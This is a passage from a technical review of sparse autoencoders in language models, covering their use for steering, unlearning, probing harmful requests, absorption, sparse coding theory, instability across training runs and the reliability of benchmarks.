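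output score = (1 − r/V) · p

and subtract the same quantity for the unedited model, which is close to zero on a neutral prompt. No labels are necessary.

Arad and colleagues contrast two latents in Gemma-2. The one in layer 8 fires on the word "primary" and has an output score of 0.000005. Steering with it at high strength made the model repeat "school" endlessly, as if continuing from "primary". The one in layer 22 promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl with messy hair in a crowd. Latents in early layers mostly resembled the first, and latents in late layers mostly resembled the second. Few had both a clear trigger and a clear effect.

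After Arad and colleagues dropped latents with an output score below 0.1, the SAE scored 0.546 at layer 20 and 0.470 at layer 31 of Gemma-2-9B on AxBench. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement over AxBench's own figures of 0.191 and 0.140. But their rerun without any filter already scored higher than those figures, at 0.293 and 0.387, perhaps because they sampled different instructions. The filter itself therefore multiplied the score by about 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. With it, the SAE came close to LoRA at layer 20 and beat ReFT-r1 at layer 31, but prompting still scored about twice as high.

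The filter also favors the SAE. Each concept in the test corresponds to one latent, so dropping a weak latent also drops its concept from the SAE's average, while the other methods' averages include all the concepts. Someone who wants to steer towards a particular concept can't drop it when the SAE has no good latent for it.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, propose a different measure. They amplify a latent and record how much more or less concentrated the model's predictions for the next token become:

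C = −(1/k) Σ log p, summed over the k most likely tokens

Latents that change C the most, in either direction, are candidates for steering. Average steering scores for their SAEs were:

| Latents used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by change in C | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Part of the advantage may come from the researchers testing several groups of latents for steering and keeping the best group for each SAE. Still, both measures roughly doubled the scores, which is good evidence that many latents have little useful effect on what a model writes.

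### What labels contribute

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic descriptions with tags, such as "baseball", that people had put on posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. For each latent, they calculated the share of a post's tokens that activated it and predicted a tag when that share passed a threshold. They scored the matches with a version of F1 adjusted for how common each tag is. They discarded tags with fewer than 50 posts and latents with an output score below 0.001, and kept the 50 best pairs of latent and tag.

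For each pair, they tested 20 strengths on 20 instructions, using cross-validation so that no instruction helped choose the strength at which it was scored. On tags from several of the eleven sites, the SAE came close to the LoRA score from AxBench. Prompting was still better overall, but it had lost most of its lead in including the concept. The SAE still lagged mainly in fluency and in following instructions. Jørgensen and Hansen call steering with latents "controlled damage" and think it is more useful for checking what a latent does than for running a product.

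Jørgensen and Hansen present tuning the steering strength separately for each latent as a change from AxBench. But according to Wu and colleagues, AxBench also chose the strength separately for each concept, so this is unlikely to explain much of the improvement. The output score also contributed only modestly. Even without it, the latents Jørgensen and Hansen selected steered better than random ones when both kept their original descriptions. The gain therefore came partly from finding better latents and partly from giving them better descriptions.

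This seems to contradict AxBench, where using labels to choose latents didn't help. The results probably differ because the two studies used different selection methods. Wu and colleagues fixed a concept and looked for its best latent, even if that latent was poor. Jørgensen and Hansen searched all the latents and tags and kept the best matches, so they could ignore any tag that the SAE represented badly.

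Another weakness of the comparison with LoRA is that LoRA was scored on AxBench's original concepts, while the SAE was tested on tags, which are simpler. Prompting scored higher on the tags than on the original concepts, and LoRA might have too. A fairer test would train LoRA and a difference-of-means vector on the same tagged posts.

SAEs were attractive for steering because they seemed to offer control without labels, and these results only partly support that hope. An SAE can find directions that change a model's output without anyone naming a concept first, and output scores can identify many of the effective ones. But people still need labels or good descriptions to know what each direction will produce. If they have enough labels to pick the right latent for a chosen concept, they can also use those labels to train a competing method.

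### Whether understandable latents steer better

Wang and colleagues tested whether SAEs with latents that are easier to describe are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three language models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To measure interpretability, they had a language model describe each latent from examples and then predict which new texts would activate it. They then compared each SAE's average prediction accuracy with its steering score.

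They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. It came to 0.298, which means that, ignoring ties, the more interpretable of two SAEs also steered better about 65% of the time. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, with a tau of 0.54 when about 50 latents were active per token, and disappeared among the least sparse. Jørgensen and Hansen, by contrast, found that sparsity made little difference to steering once they had matched latents with tags.

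Wang and colleagues also report that interpretability stops mattering once they select the most effective latents. Their evidence is a tau of −0.07 between an SAE's interpretability and the percentage by which selection improved its steering. An SAE that starts with a high steering score has less room for a large percentage gain, so the result doesn't show that interpretability is unrelated to the final steering score.

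A small change in training may make an SAE latent's effect in steering match its description more closely. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) added a penalty on the squared weights of SAEs for Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Steering succeeded in 13.0% of trials with the penalty and 6.3% without it. The quality of a latent's description also became a better predictor of success, though the correlation was still only 0.14.

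These success rates count only latents for which a language model could produce a valid description. All 300 latents from the ordinary SAE had one, but only 185 of the 300 from the SAE trained with the penalty did. If steering had failed with the other 115, the improved rate would have been 8.0%. The penalty also left only 1,699 working latents out of 16,384. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that much of the benefit came from this pruning, and that training a smaller SAE from the start might work as well, though they did not test one.

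### Whether sparsity reduces side effects

Steering along one direction can disturb other concepts. Sparsity should limit this by letting an edit change only a few latents. *Steered Generation via Gradient-Based Optimization on Sparse Query Features* (Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas, 2026) tested this with two autoencoders that differed only in the penalty on their latents. One used an L1 penalty, which drives most latents to zero, and the other used an L2 penalty, which shrinks them but rarely to exactly zero.

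Their language models read a small map in text form and wrote a path from start to goal. The researchers wanted to steer towards short paths, safe paths that kept away from walls, or long paths. They edited the attention queries, the vectors that determine which earlier tokens the model draws information from. For each kind of path k, they averaged the latents over examples to get a centre, and let d_k be the squared distance from the current latents to that centre. They then changed the latents in small steps to increase

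P(target) = exp(−d_target) / Σₖ exp(−d_k)

Side effects here are changes in the distance to non-target centres. Both autoencoders reached the target about equally well, but the L2 version caused larger side effects in all three language models, up to 4.9 times as large. When most latents are exactly zero, the centres probably share fewer latents, so moving towards one has less effect on the distance to the others.

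Drift among latents isn't the same as damage to the text, however. The same study also steered the ordinary queries without any autoencoder, and the results for paths were much closer. In per cent, for short, safe and long paths:

| Model | Success, sparse | Success, no autoencoder | Invalid paths, sparse | Invalid paths, no autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.5 / 15.2 / 8.4 | 54.0 / 14.8 / 7.8 | 21.0 / 20.1 / 21.6 | 26.7 / 23.5 / 24.7 |
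| Phi-3-mini | 38.9 / 10.4 / 5.2 | 38.0 / 9.4 / 4.9 | 54.2 / 52.3 / 52.2 | 54.7 / 55.0 / 55.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40.4 / 9.6 / 5.9 | 39.9 / 9.3 / 5.0 | 43.0 / 43.0 / 42.2 | 48.0 / 45.8 / 48.8 |

The sparse version always did better, but by at most 1.5 points in success and 6.6 points in invalid paths. The gradual search itself reduced side effects much more. Bhattacharyya and Rooshenas used the search without an autoencoder on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. In the Qwen model, it changed the next-token probabilities by 0.002 on average, on a scale where 0 means no change. A difference-of-means vector changed them by 0.107 and produced a smaller gain in truthful, informative answers.

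Side effects also vary greatly between latents. Duan steered with 300 latents in each of four models and measured how consistently each one changed the output and how many later latents it disturbed. Simple properties of a latent, such as how many other directions lie close to its own, partly predicted both measures. Choosing latents by these predictions gave cleaner steering on new texts, but the benefit differed by model. The selected latents were both more consistent and less disruptive in GPT-2-small, only more consistent in Pythia-70M, and only less disruptive in Llama-3.1-8B. A developer would therefore have to refit the predictor for each new model and SAE.

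### Selection methods from late 2026

An SAE often splits a concept among several similar latents, some of which look unimportant on their own, and this makes it harder to choose which to steer with. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, start with latents that differ strongly between good and bad example outputs. They then add latents with similar directions, giving closer matches more weight. Adding these neighbours improved four existing selection methods by 0.02 to 4.5 percentage points.

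The study's other comparison is more relevant here because the SAE methods and the simple vectors both used the same kind of contrasting examples. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the "knowledge conflicts" task, the model must choose between information in the prompt and what it learned in training.

| Method | Llama-2-7B: knowledge conflicts | Llama-2-7B: sentiment | Gemma-2-2B: knowledge conflicts | Gemma-2-2B: sentiment |
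|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 38.1 | 38.2 | 41.1 | 38.5 |
| Difference of means | 63.6 | 45.0 | 60.3 | 42.5 |
| Probe direction | 65.4 | 47.6 | 42.4 | 44.8 |
| Best SAE method | 71.3 | 66.9 | 60.1 | 50.5 |

Taking the best of eight SAE variants gives the SAEs an advantage, but in Llama-2-7B even the weakest variant did at least as well as the difference of means. An SAE may therefore be useful for cleaning up a direction found with labels, by keeping only the parts that matter. Conmy and Nanda had seen a hint of this when they removed the directions for spaces. Liu and colleagues did not compare their methods with prompting.

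Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, did include prompting, on a task with seven kinds of question, such as questions about causes, evidence or alternatives. The method calculates how often each latent fires in examples of each kind. If a latent fires with probability p in one set of texts and q in another, the difference between the sets is

j = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q), where H(p) = −p log p − (1 − p) log(1 − p)

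With logarithms to base 2, a latent that fires 60% of the time in one set and 20% in the other contributes about 0.12, and a latent with equal rates contributes 0. Morise searches for a combination of latents that should bring the model's firing rates close to those of the target set without moving them too far from those on ordinary text. In Gemma-2-9B, this produced the intended kind of question more often than prompting did for five of the seven kinds.

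This is one of the few results in which SAE steering beats a prompt, but the test favoured steering in several ways. Morise built the vectors from more than 10,000 examples of each kind of question, while the prompt contained only an instruction. The reported scores are the best from many steering strengths. The language model that judged the results had also helped filter the examples, so the vectors may reflect that model's criteria for each category.

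Choosing a steering strength remains difficult. In a model with 9 billion parameters, *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that 2.7% of the selected latents at layer 20 and 46% at layer 36 did not respond at any tested strength. *Sparse-to-Sparse Feature Learning for Cross-Layer Analysis and Steering* (Kaneko, Niwa and Baldwin, 2026) compares methods at strengths that change the model's output probabilities by the same amount. This is fairer than using the same α for every method, because the same α can have a weak effect with one method and a severe effect with another.

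### Removing knowledge or behaviour

Developers may also want to suppress a behaviour, and prompts are weaker at this because a determined user can try to talk the model out of following them. Wu and colleagues mention a favourable result for SAEs from 2024, in which Adam Karvonen and colleagues used them to stop a model from writing regular expressions in its code. No other method in that comparison was better at both preventing regular expressions and preserving the model's other abilities. However, regular expressions are easy to recognise, which probably helps in finding a suitable latent and intervening only when it fires.

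Knowledge has proved harder to remove. In 2024 Eoin Farrell, Yeu-Tong Lau and Arthur Conmy tried to make two small Gemma models forget biology that could help someone build a weapon. Setting the relevant latents to zero did not work, so they set each one to a negative value whenever it fired, which pushes the model's activations away from the concept. Changing single latents this way removed some of the knowledge with few side effects outside biology. Removing more required changing several latents at once, and the side effects were then at least as large as those of an existing fine-tuning method.

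Zeroing may fail partly because the procedure adds the reconstruction error, and any information about biology in it, back after the edit. Other latents may also carry part of the same knowledge. SAEs have done better at suppressing a style of output, which doesn't require finding every trace of a subject. When Liu and colleagues steered Llama-2-7B away from toxic text, their best SAE method succeeded 85.3% of the time, compared with 67.9% for the difference of means and 62.8% without steering. On Gemma-2-2B the figures were 75.5%, 70.8% and 62.5%.

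Steering of this kind leaves the model's weights unchanged, so anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the steering. A company that runs the model on its own servers can apply it to every request.

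## Whether poor results come from the goal or from current training methods

A weak result from an SAE could mean that separated concepts are not much use for the task, or only that current SAEs separate them badly. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues faced this question when a few latents did worse than a linear probe at detecting disguised harmful requests. The possible causes they considered come down to four:

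| Possible cause | What it would mean for harmful requests | Could better SAE training fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no such concept | The labels follow people's judgement, and the model has only related concepts, such as violence and crime | No |
| The SAE missed the concept | Part of what makes a request harmful lies along a direction that is not in the dictionary | Yes |
| The SAE split or distorted the concept | Each latent covers some harmful requests, and none covers them all | Yes |
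| A few clean concepts do not generalise better | The latents are accurate, but a short list of them leaves out too much or includes misleading ones | No |

Smith and colleagues suspect that the poor results come from both the goal and current training methods. The linear probe's near-perfect score shows that the activations contain a usable direction for harmful intent. But that direction might combine dozens of concepts, so the score does not show that the model has a single concept for an SAE to find.

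### Splitting and absorption

Distorted latents are easiest to study with spelling, because a word's first letter is unambiguous. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) trained linear probes to read a word's first letter from a language model's activations, then looked for the SAE latent that best matched each probe. None of the SAEs identified first letters as well as the probes did.

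One reason is splitting, in which several narrower latents replace a broad one. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B had one latent for tokens starting with a capital L and another for tokens starting with a lower-case l. This does little harm, because a probe that uses both latents can still recognise the letter.

Absorption is harder to notice. In another SAE, one latent seemed to mean "starts with S" and fired on most such words, but not on "short". A separate latent for "short" fired instead, and its direction contained a small "starts with S" component. This component was only about a fifth as large as in the main latent, but the "short" latent fired about five times as strongly, so the model received roughly the same signal. When Chanin and colleagues switched off the "short" latent, the model became much less able to name the first letter. Switching it off had no significant effect when they first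 removed the "starts with S" component from its direction.

The sparsity penalty causes this. Suppose the direction s means "starts with S", the direction h carries everything else about the word "short", and the two are perpendicular and of length 1. The activations for "short" are then s + h, and two dictionaries can rebuild them exactly:

separate latents s and h: penalty = λ(1 + 1) = 2λ

latents s and (s + h)/√2: penalty = λ√2 ≈ 1.41λ

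In the dictionary with the lower penalty, the S latent has to switch off on "short", and the encoder can do this by giving it a negative weight on h. This slightly reduces the penalty each time "short" occurs and does not increase the loss on other words, so training favours the distorted version. Chanin and colleagues proved that this happens whenever one concept always implies another, and found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. Changing the size or sparsity of the SAE did not remove it. A latent for deception could therefore look reliable but miss one particular kind of deception.

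It is less clear how much absorption contributes to the poor results in practical tests. Matryoshka SAEs, which arrange their latents in a hierarchy, reduce absorption considerably, so they should be much better for probing if absorption is the main problem. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight designs, including a Matryoshka SAE, and found no statistically significant improvement from the newer designs.

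### Missing information and misleading latents

Smith and colleagues' dense probe lost 0.048 AUROC on the shifted data when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. A dense probe can use every dimension, so the SAE must have discarded useful information. The loss was negligible on ordinary test data, presumably because the probe could use other information that the SAE had kept.

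Further training on chats recovered only about a fifth of this loss, although it closed about half the gap between probes on a few latents and the dense probe. Smith and colleagues also trained SAEs on chats from scratch, reset some latents so they could learn something new, and added the probe's training prompts to the SAE's training data. None of these changes made a significant difference. Unsuitable training data explains part of the failure, but probably not most of it. However, they warn that their measurements may have been too noisy to show small improvements.

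Another possibility is that the SAE represents misleading patterns as cleanly as real ones. If so, a short list of latents gives no protection against spurious correlations. Kantamneni and colleagues checked this in the experiment where a language model, which had information about how the test data would differ from the training data, ranked eight latents by the relevance of their descriptions. On three tasks where SAE probes had done badly on shifted data, the researchers removed latents from the bottom of the ranking until one was left.

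| Task | How the test data differed | Change in AUROC from eight latents to one |
|---|---|---|
| Does the text mention a living room? | Translated into French | +0.024 |
| Does one sentence follow from another? | Harder examples | +0.052 |
| Is this historical figure a politician? | Altered names or cartoon characters | −0.077 |

The paper's main text calls the change of 0.077 an increase, but it must be a decrease. The same text concludes that the politician task needs all eight latents, and the appendix says that removal failed on that task.

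Even the two gains were much smaller than the drop in performance between ordinary and shifted data, so misleading latents were not the main problem. The living-room latent's failure on French text looks more like splitting, with the latent covering the English phrase instead of the idea.

The rankings were also imperfect. The latent ranked last for living rooms was described as responding to laboratory equipment, but it scored 0.65 on the French text, the best of all eight. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the description was wrong or that the French texts contained some accidental pattern. Either way, someone who removed latents based on their descriptions would have discarded the most useful one.

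### Concepts that a linear probe cannot read

In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues attribute SAEs' poor results to the way SAEs learn their dictionaries, and they think linear probes have a weakness too. Their argument starts from a possibility that researchers often overlook, which is that a model stores every concept along a straight direction but the concepts can't be read back with weighted sums.

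The invented layer from the start of the report shows why. Its two neurons store Korean text, citations and web requests as directions 120 degrees apart. The dot product of the activations with the citation direction is 1 when only a citation is present. If Korean text at strength 2 is also present, the result is 0, the same as for a token with none of the three concepts.

No other choice of weights solves the problem. One token can combine a citation with Korean text at strength 2, and another can combine a citation with a web request at strength 2. The three directions cancel out when added equally, so the scores of these two tokens always average 0, and at least one must score no higher than the empty token. A search for the code with the smallest penalty finds the citation in both tokens.

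The same problem limits larger layers. Suppose a model stores m concepts, of which at most k are active at once. Ignoring constants, the number of dimensions needed to recover them is

nonlinear recovery: k · ln(m/k)

linear recovery: (k² / ln k) · ln(m/k)

For a million concepts with 100 active, ln(m/k) is ln 10,000, or about 9.21. Nonlinear recovery needs about 100 × 9.21, or 920 dimensions. Linear recovery needs about (10,000 / 4.61) × 9.21, or 20,000 dimensions. A typical layer has 4,096 dimensions, which is enough for nonlinear recovery but far too few for linear recovery.

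These requirements also depend on constant factors, however. Barin-Pacela and colleagues found experimentally that the constant for nonlinear recovery is about 2, which raises the requirement to about 1,840 dimensions, still well below the size of a typical layer. The constant for linear recovery depends on how much error is acceptable. If it were 0.2, the requirement would fall to 4,000, and a typical layer would be just large enough.

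### Tests with a perfect dictionary

An SAE's encoder is nonlinear, but it computes each code in one quick step that it learned from its training data. Per-input sparse coding instead solves a separate problem for every activation vector x. With a fixed dictionary D, it looks for the code z that minimises

½‖x − Dz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

The algorithm, called FISTA, starts with every latent at zero. It changes the code slightly to improve the reconstruction, pulls all the latents towards zero, and repeats these steps 100 to 300 times. A latent can switch on early in the search and off again later. The search does not depend on which concepts occurred together in training, so a new combination should cause no special difficulty.

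Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this on artificial activations with 50 to 10,000 known concepts. The task was to decide whether one target concept was above a threshold. In training, the target concept appeared only with concepts from one half of the list, and in the test it appeared only with concepts from the other half.

In the oracle test, FISTA used the true dictionary, and a classifier trained on the resulting codes was about 97% accurate on the new combinations, however many concepts there were. The activations therefore still contained the information, and sparse codes could recover it. When the method learned its own dictionary, it reached 92% with up to 500 concepts, compared with 83% for a linear probe. With thousands of concepts, it was less accurate than the linear probe. SAE codes had no consistent advantage over the raw activations at any size.

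This experiment bears on the disagreement between Nanda and Marks about whether SAE probes fail because the SAE missed the right concepts. With a perfect dictionary, the sparse codes clearly beat the linear probe on unfamiliar data, as Nanda would expect. But the label depended on a single concept, which is the most favourable case for a sparse code. Marks had in mind labels such as harmful intent, which might depend on dozens of concepts, and the experiment did not test such labels.

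### Why a better encoder is not enough

An SAE could fail because its dictionary contains the wrong directions or because its encoder picks the wrong latents. To distinguish these causes, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept each trained SAE's dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA, a slower search method. They measured the average correlation between the recovered codes and the true concepts, which is 1 for perfect recovery. Most of the SAEs scored between 0.15 and 0.4 with either encoder, while FISTA with its own learned dictionary scored between 0.75 and 0.95 when there were few enough concepts for it to learn. If a dictionary has no direction for a concept, even an ideal search can only represent that concept as a mixture of others.

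A poorly chosen sparsity penalty does not explain the result. With 5,000 concepts, the best setting for FISTA raised the correlation from about 0.25 to 0.4 for some SAEs, while the true dictionary gave about 0.95. More data did not help the SAEs much. With 100 concepts, increasing the number of training examples from 100 to 1,000 improved the slower method from about 0.5 to 0.98, while standard and TopK SAEs levelled off at around 0.4 and JumpReLU SAEs got worse.

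The researchers also tried a more powerful encoder in a small example with three concepts. It reconstructed familiar combinations almost perfectly, but it represented every example of a new combination as one of the combinations from training. This failure resembles that of the image encoders that put new combinations in the wrong part of the code.

Even if the dictionary is at fault, the problem is hard to fix. With 5,000 concepts, the slower method's directions had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.25 with the true ones, no better than the SAEs' directions. TopK SAEs learned good directions with 100 concepts but also failed with 5,000. Language models probably have far more concepts than that, so the oracle test shows what a good dictionary could do but not how to get one.

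### Results on real activations

Nobody knows the true dictionary of a real language model, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues could compare only performance on tasks. They trained classifiers for eight kinds of text on each method's codes. Average accuracy, in per cent, was:

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe on activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| SAE | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| Learned dictionary with FISTA | 92.38 | 95.79 |

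On Gemma-2-2B, FISTA with a learned dictionary beat the SAE on all eight tasks and the linear probe on six. Its average lead over the linear probe was 0.17 percentage points in both models, which would hardly justify running a 200-step search on every input. Its 1.2-point lead over the SAE on Gemma is better evidence that SAE training fails to capture some of what sparse codes could offer.

These tests used ordinary held-out texts. The theory predicts a large advantage only on new combinations of concepts, and no public benchmark of natural text holds out known combinations. Its main prediction is therefore still untested on a real model.

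The theory implies that a linear probe can score well on familiar data and still fail on new combinations of concepts. If a concept always appears with the same other concepts in training, the probe can learn to detect those instead. In one of the artificial tests, the linear probe was 68% accurate on new combinations, compared with 88% for FISTA with a learned dictionary. Training on examples that show the target concept in as many different contexts as possible should therefore make a probe more reliable.

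Linear probes have nevertheless done very well on real shifted data, including the disguised harmful requests. One reason may be that reading a single concept is much easier than reading all of them. With 10,000 artificial concepts, a linear readout trained on the true values had an average correlation of less than 0.1 with them, but it still detected the target concept in new combinations with an AUROC of about 0.93. Detecting one concept is enough to monitor for one kind of misuse, but not to produce a complete list of a model's concepts.

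Language models may also store important concepts only in forms that are easy to read. A model's next layer cannot run a 200-step search, so a concept that only such a search can find may be of little use to the model. Bricken and colleagues had this worry when they chose a simple encoder for their SAEs in 2023.

### Differences between training runs

If a model has one true set of concepts and SAEs are good at finding it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should learn much the same latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training SAEs that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave it the same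 partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Two sparse autoencoders (SAEs) with about 32,000 latents each for Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents, and SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted well when it would fire. A single SAE therefore misses many concepts that another run would find. This is a strong objection to treating one SAE as a complete inventory of concepts, but a much weaker objection to using it to look for ideas, since each run can still find real concepts.

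Longer training made the runs more alike, which suggests that some of the instability comes from unfinished training, but larger dictionaries made them less alike. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives one useful way of dividing up the activations, and that other ways may be equally valid. Gerasimov and colleagues (2026) later found that individual latents often do not recur across runs, but the wider spaces they span mostly do recur. Different runs may therefore capture much of the same information and divide it differently.

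### Massive activations

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found a more specific cause of instability. Many language models produce a few enormous activation values, often at the start of a text, which affect where the model attends. These values can make a single direction account for up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer.

An SAE can reconstruct this dominant signal in many ways. If the signal has strength 10, one latent that points exactly along the dominant direction can supply it with an activation of 10. Two latents tilted 60 degrees to either side, each with an activation of 10, can also supply it, because each contributes 5 along the direction and their sideways parts cancel. A TopK SAE limits only the number of active latents, so as long as both solutions fit within the limit, training does not favor the simpler one, and different runs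 settle on different combinations.

These arbitrary latents can look very important. Delisle and Tan switched off one latent at a time and ranked the latents by how much worse the language model's predictions became. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the top 50 had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. The predictions became worse mostly because switching off a latent disrupted the cancellation between latents. Researchers often use such rankings to choose which latents to study, so they may have spent time on latents that were accidents of training.

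The dominant direction also makes reconstruction scores look better than they should. If it accounts for a share w of the variation and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

unexplained share of everything else ≈ reported unexplained share / (1 − w)

When the dominant direction accounts for 99% of the variation (w = 0.99), an SAE that misses 0.2% of the total misses about 20% of the variation outside that direction. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variation but missed 33% of the variation outside the dominant direction.

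To repair this, the researchers removed the dominant direction before training the SAE and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, between 4% and 39.5% of the top 50 latents had recurred in another run. With the change, between 73% and 99.5% did. The new SAEs also did up to 44% less damage when their reconstructions replaced the model's activations.

Practical performance improved much less. On four text classification tasks, average accuracy with 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point in every model. Across the whole dictionary, 44% to 68% of latents recurred, so most of the disagreement between runs has some other cause. In a steering test, the researchers tried to make models switch between "is" and "are" when the subject of a sentence changed. The success rate rose from 0% to 37.5% in Pythia-1.4B, but only to 7.1% in GPT-2 and 2.0% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

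Massive activations also cannot explain the best-known negative results, most of which came from Gemma-2 models. In those models, 87% to 92% of the top 50 latents recurred without the repair. In Google DeepMind's public SAEs for Gemma-2, which Kantamneni and colleagues used, total error is almost the same as error outside the dominant direction.

### Comparisons with partly random SAEs

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, asked whether the usual tests can identify a good dictionary. They first built artificial activations in 100 dimensions from 3,200 known concepts, with about 20 active at a time. When some concepts were much rarer than others, as in real text, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the concepts and the other three only 7–9%, almost all of them among the most frequent.

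The test was severe because the layer had no dimensions to spare. By the formula for nonlinear recovery, 20 active concepts out of 3,200 need about 100 dimensions, even before multiplying by a constant. But the directions could be found, since TopK recovered 99.9% of the concepts when all were equally common. On the same data, a closely related design, BatchTopK, recovered 3 out of 3,200. Such a large difference between similar designs points to a fault in training.

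On real activations from Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary SAEs with three handicapped versions. One kept its random decoder directions throughout training, one kept its random encoder weights, and one could move its decoder directions only a limited distance from their random starting points. The handicapped SAEs came close to the ordinary ones on every test:

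| Test | Handicapped SAEs | Ordinary SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| How well descriptions predict a latent's activity | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Probing with a few latents | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact without affecting others | 0.73 | 0.72 |

However, "random" overstates the handicap. Some of the closest matches came from the version that could move its directions, and that version could still learn a good deal. Its directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their starting points, which allows a turn of up to about 37 degrees. That is enough to give a latent a cosine similarity of 0.6 with almost any concept, whereas two random directions in a layer of Gemma-2-2B typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

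Even so, the comparison shows that a high score on these tests is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's concepts. If ordinary SAEs are only slightly better than deliberately weakened ones, their failure on a practical task is also weak evidence of how well a good dictionary would do.

### Whether better scores lead to better SAEs

For several years, developers improved SAEs mainly by reducing reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. *SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, showed that these improvements do not reliably make SAEs better at detecting concepts, separating them or producing latents that people can describe. Matryoshka SAEs had slightly worse reconstruction than other recent designs but separated concepts far better. Kantamneni and Engels also warn in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that reconstruction error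 may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

Average scores for how easily people can describe latents have a different weakness, because latents that contribute nothing to reconstruction can raise them. Smith and colleagues imagine an SAE for a layer with N dimensions in which N latents do all the reconstruction and every other latent responds to one particular pair of words. With 3,584 dimensions and 131,072 latents, about 97% of the latents could be described perfectly, but reconstruction would depend entirely on the other 3%. They recommend weighting each latent's score by how often the latent fires. In their own SAEs, the latents that fired most often tended to be the hardest to describe.

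Some of the newer tests have faults as well. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) checked six of the SAEBench evaluations with SAEs trained on artificial activations, where the true concepts are known. Several of the scores were noisy or did not track how well an SAE had recovered those concepts. Most new SAE designs differ from older ones in small ways, such as a different sparsity penalty, so noise in the scores can easily make a useless change look like an improvement or obscure a real one.

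Researchers who judge SAEs by reconstruction may have overlooked better training methods. In 2025 Saraswatula and Klindt rescaled activations before training so that every direction varied equally. This worsened reconstruction but improved probing with a few latents.

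## Whether separated features help find problems nobody has labelled

A linear probe can only detect a concept that someone has already named. SAEs can point researchers to concepts nobody named in advance, so Peng and colleagues expect them to be most useful for discovery.

But people also find faults in data and models by reading examples, counting words and questioning the model. An SAE is worth using only if it finds faults that these methods miss, or finds the same faults with less work.

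### Errors in data sets

Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied harmful requests using harmful prompts from one collection and harmless prompts from another. One of the latents that best separated the two groups seemed to respond to question marks. The researchers then realised that the harmful prompts were all instructions, while the harmless ones included questions, so a classifier could have done well by detecting question marks. They also found other formatting differences, such as prompts that ended in brackets. They are not sure they would have noticed the question marks with linear probes alone, though they think they could plausibly have found such patterns without SAEs, given more time.

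Kantamneni and colleagues tested this possibility on two of their 113 tasks. One used CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. A latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical text often differed from the labels, and many of the sentences in dispute were ungrammatical. The researchers then had three language models judge 1,000 sentences, and the models' majority vote differed from the label 25% of the time. An earlier check with native English speakers had found 13% disagreement, so some of the 25% may be errors by the language models.

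Ordinary logistic regression found the same kind of wrongly labelled sentence. The SAE did better in one comparison, which used only sentences where the language models disagreed with the original label. A single latent was the most accurate, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression. However, this test favours classifiers that have learned the original labels badly. A classifier that reproduced those labels perfectly would get every sentence wrong, while guessing at random would get about half of them right. All three methods were about equally accurate on the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse on the other sentences.

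The other task was to tell human writing from ChatGPT text. One latent had an AUROC of 0.82 but fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The researchers found that the AI texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They could have learned this without an SAE. When they ran the logistic regression probe over 2.8 million tokens of general text, the tokens that activated it most were also punctuation.

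The SAE still saved work, because public websites already provide descriptions of its latents. Kantamneni and colleagues also see a theoretical advantage in its separate latents, which could reveal several faults at once. A probe has only one direction, so the examples that activate it most mainly show the strongest pattern in the data. However, the descriptions of latents can mislead. In a task about places in Italy, the best latent had an AUROC of 0.989, but its automatic description was about the names of researchers and scientific authors.

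### Hypotheses about what predicts an outcome

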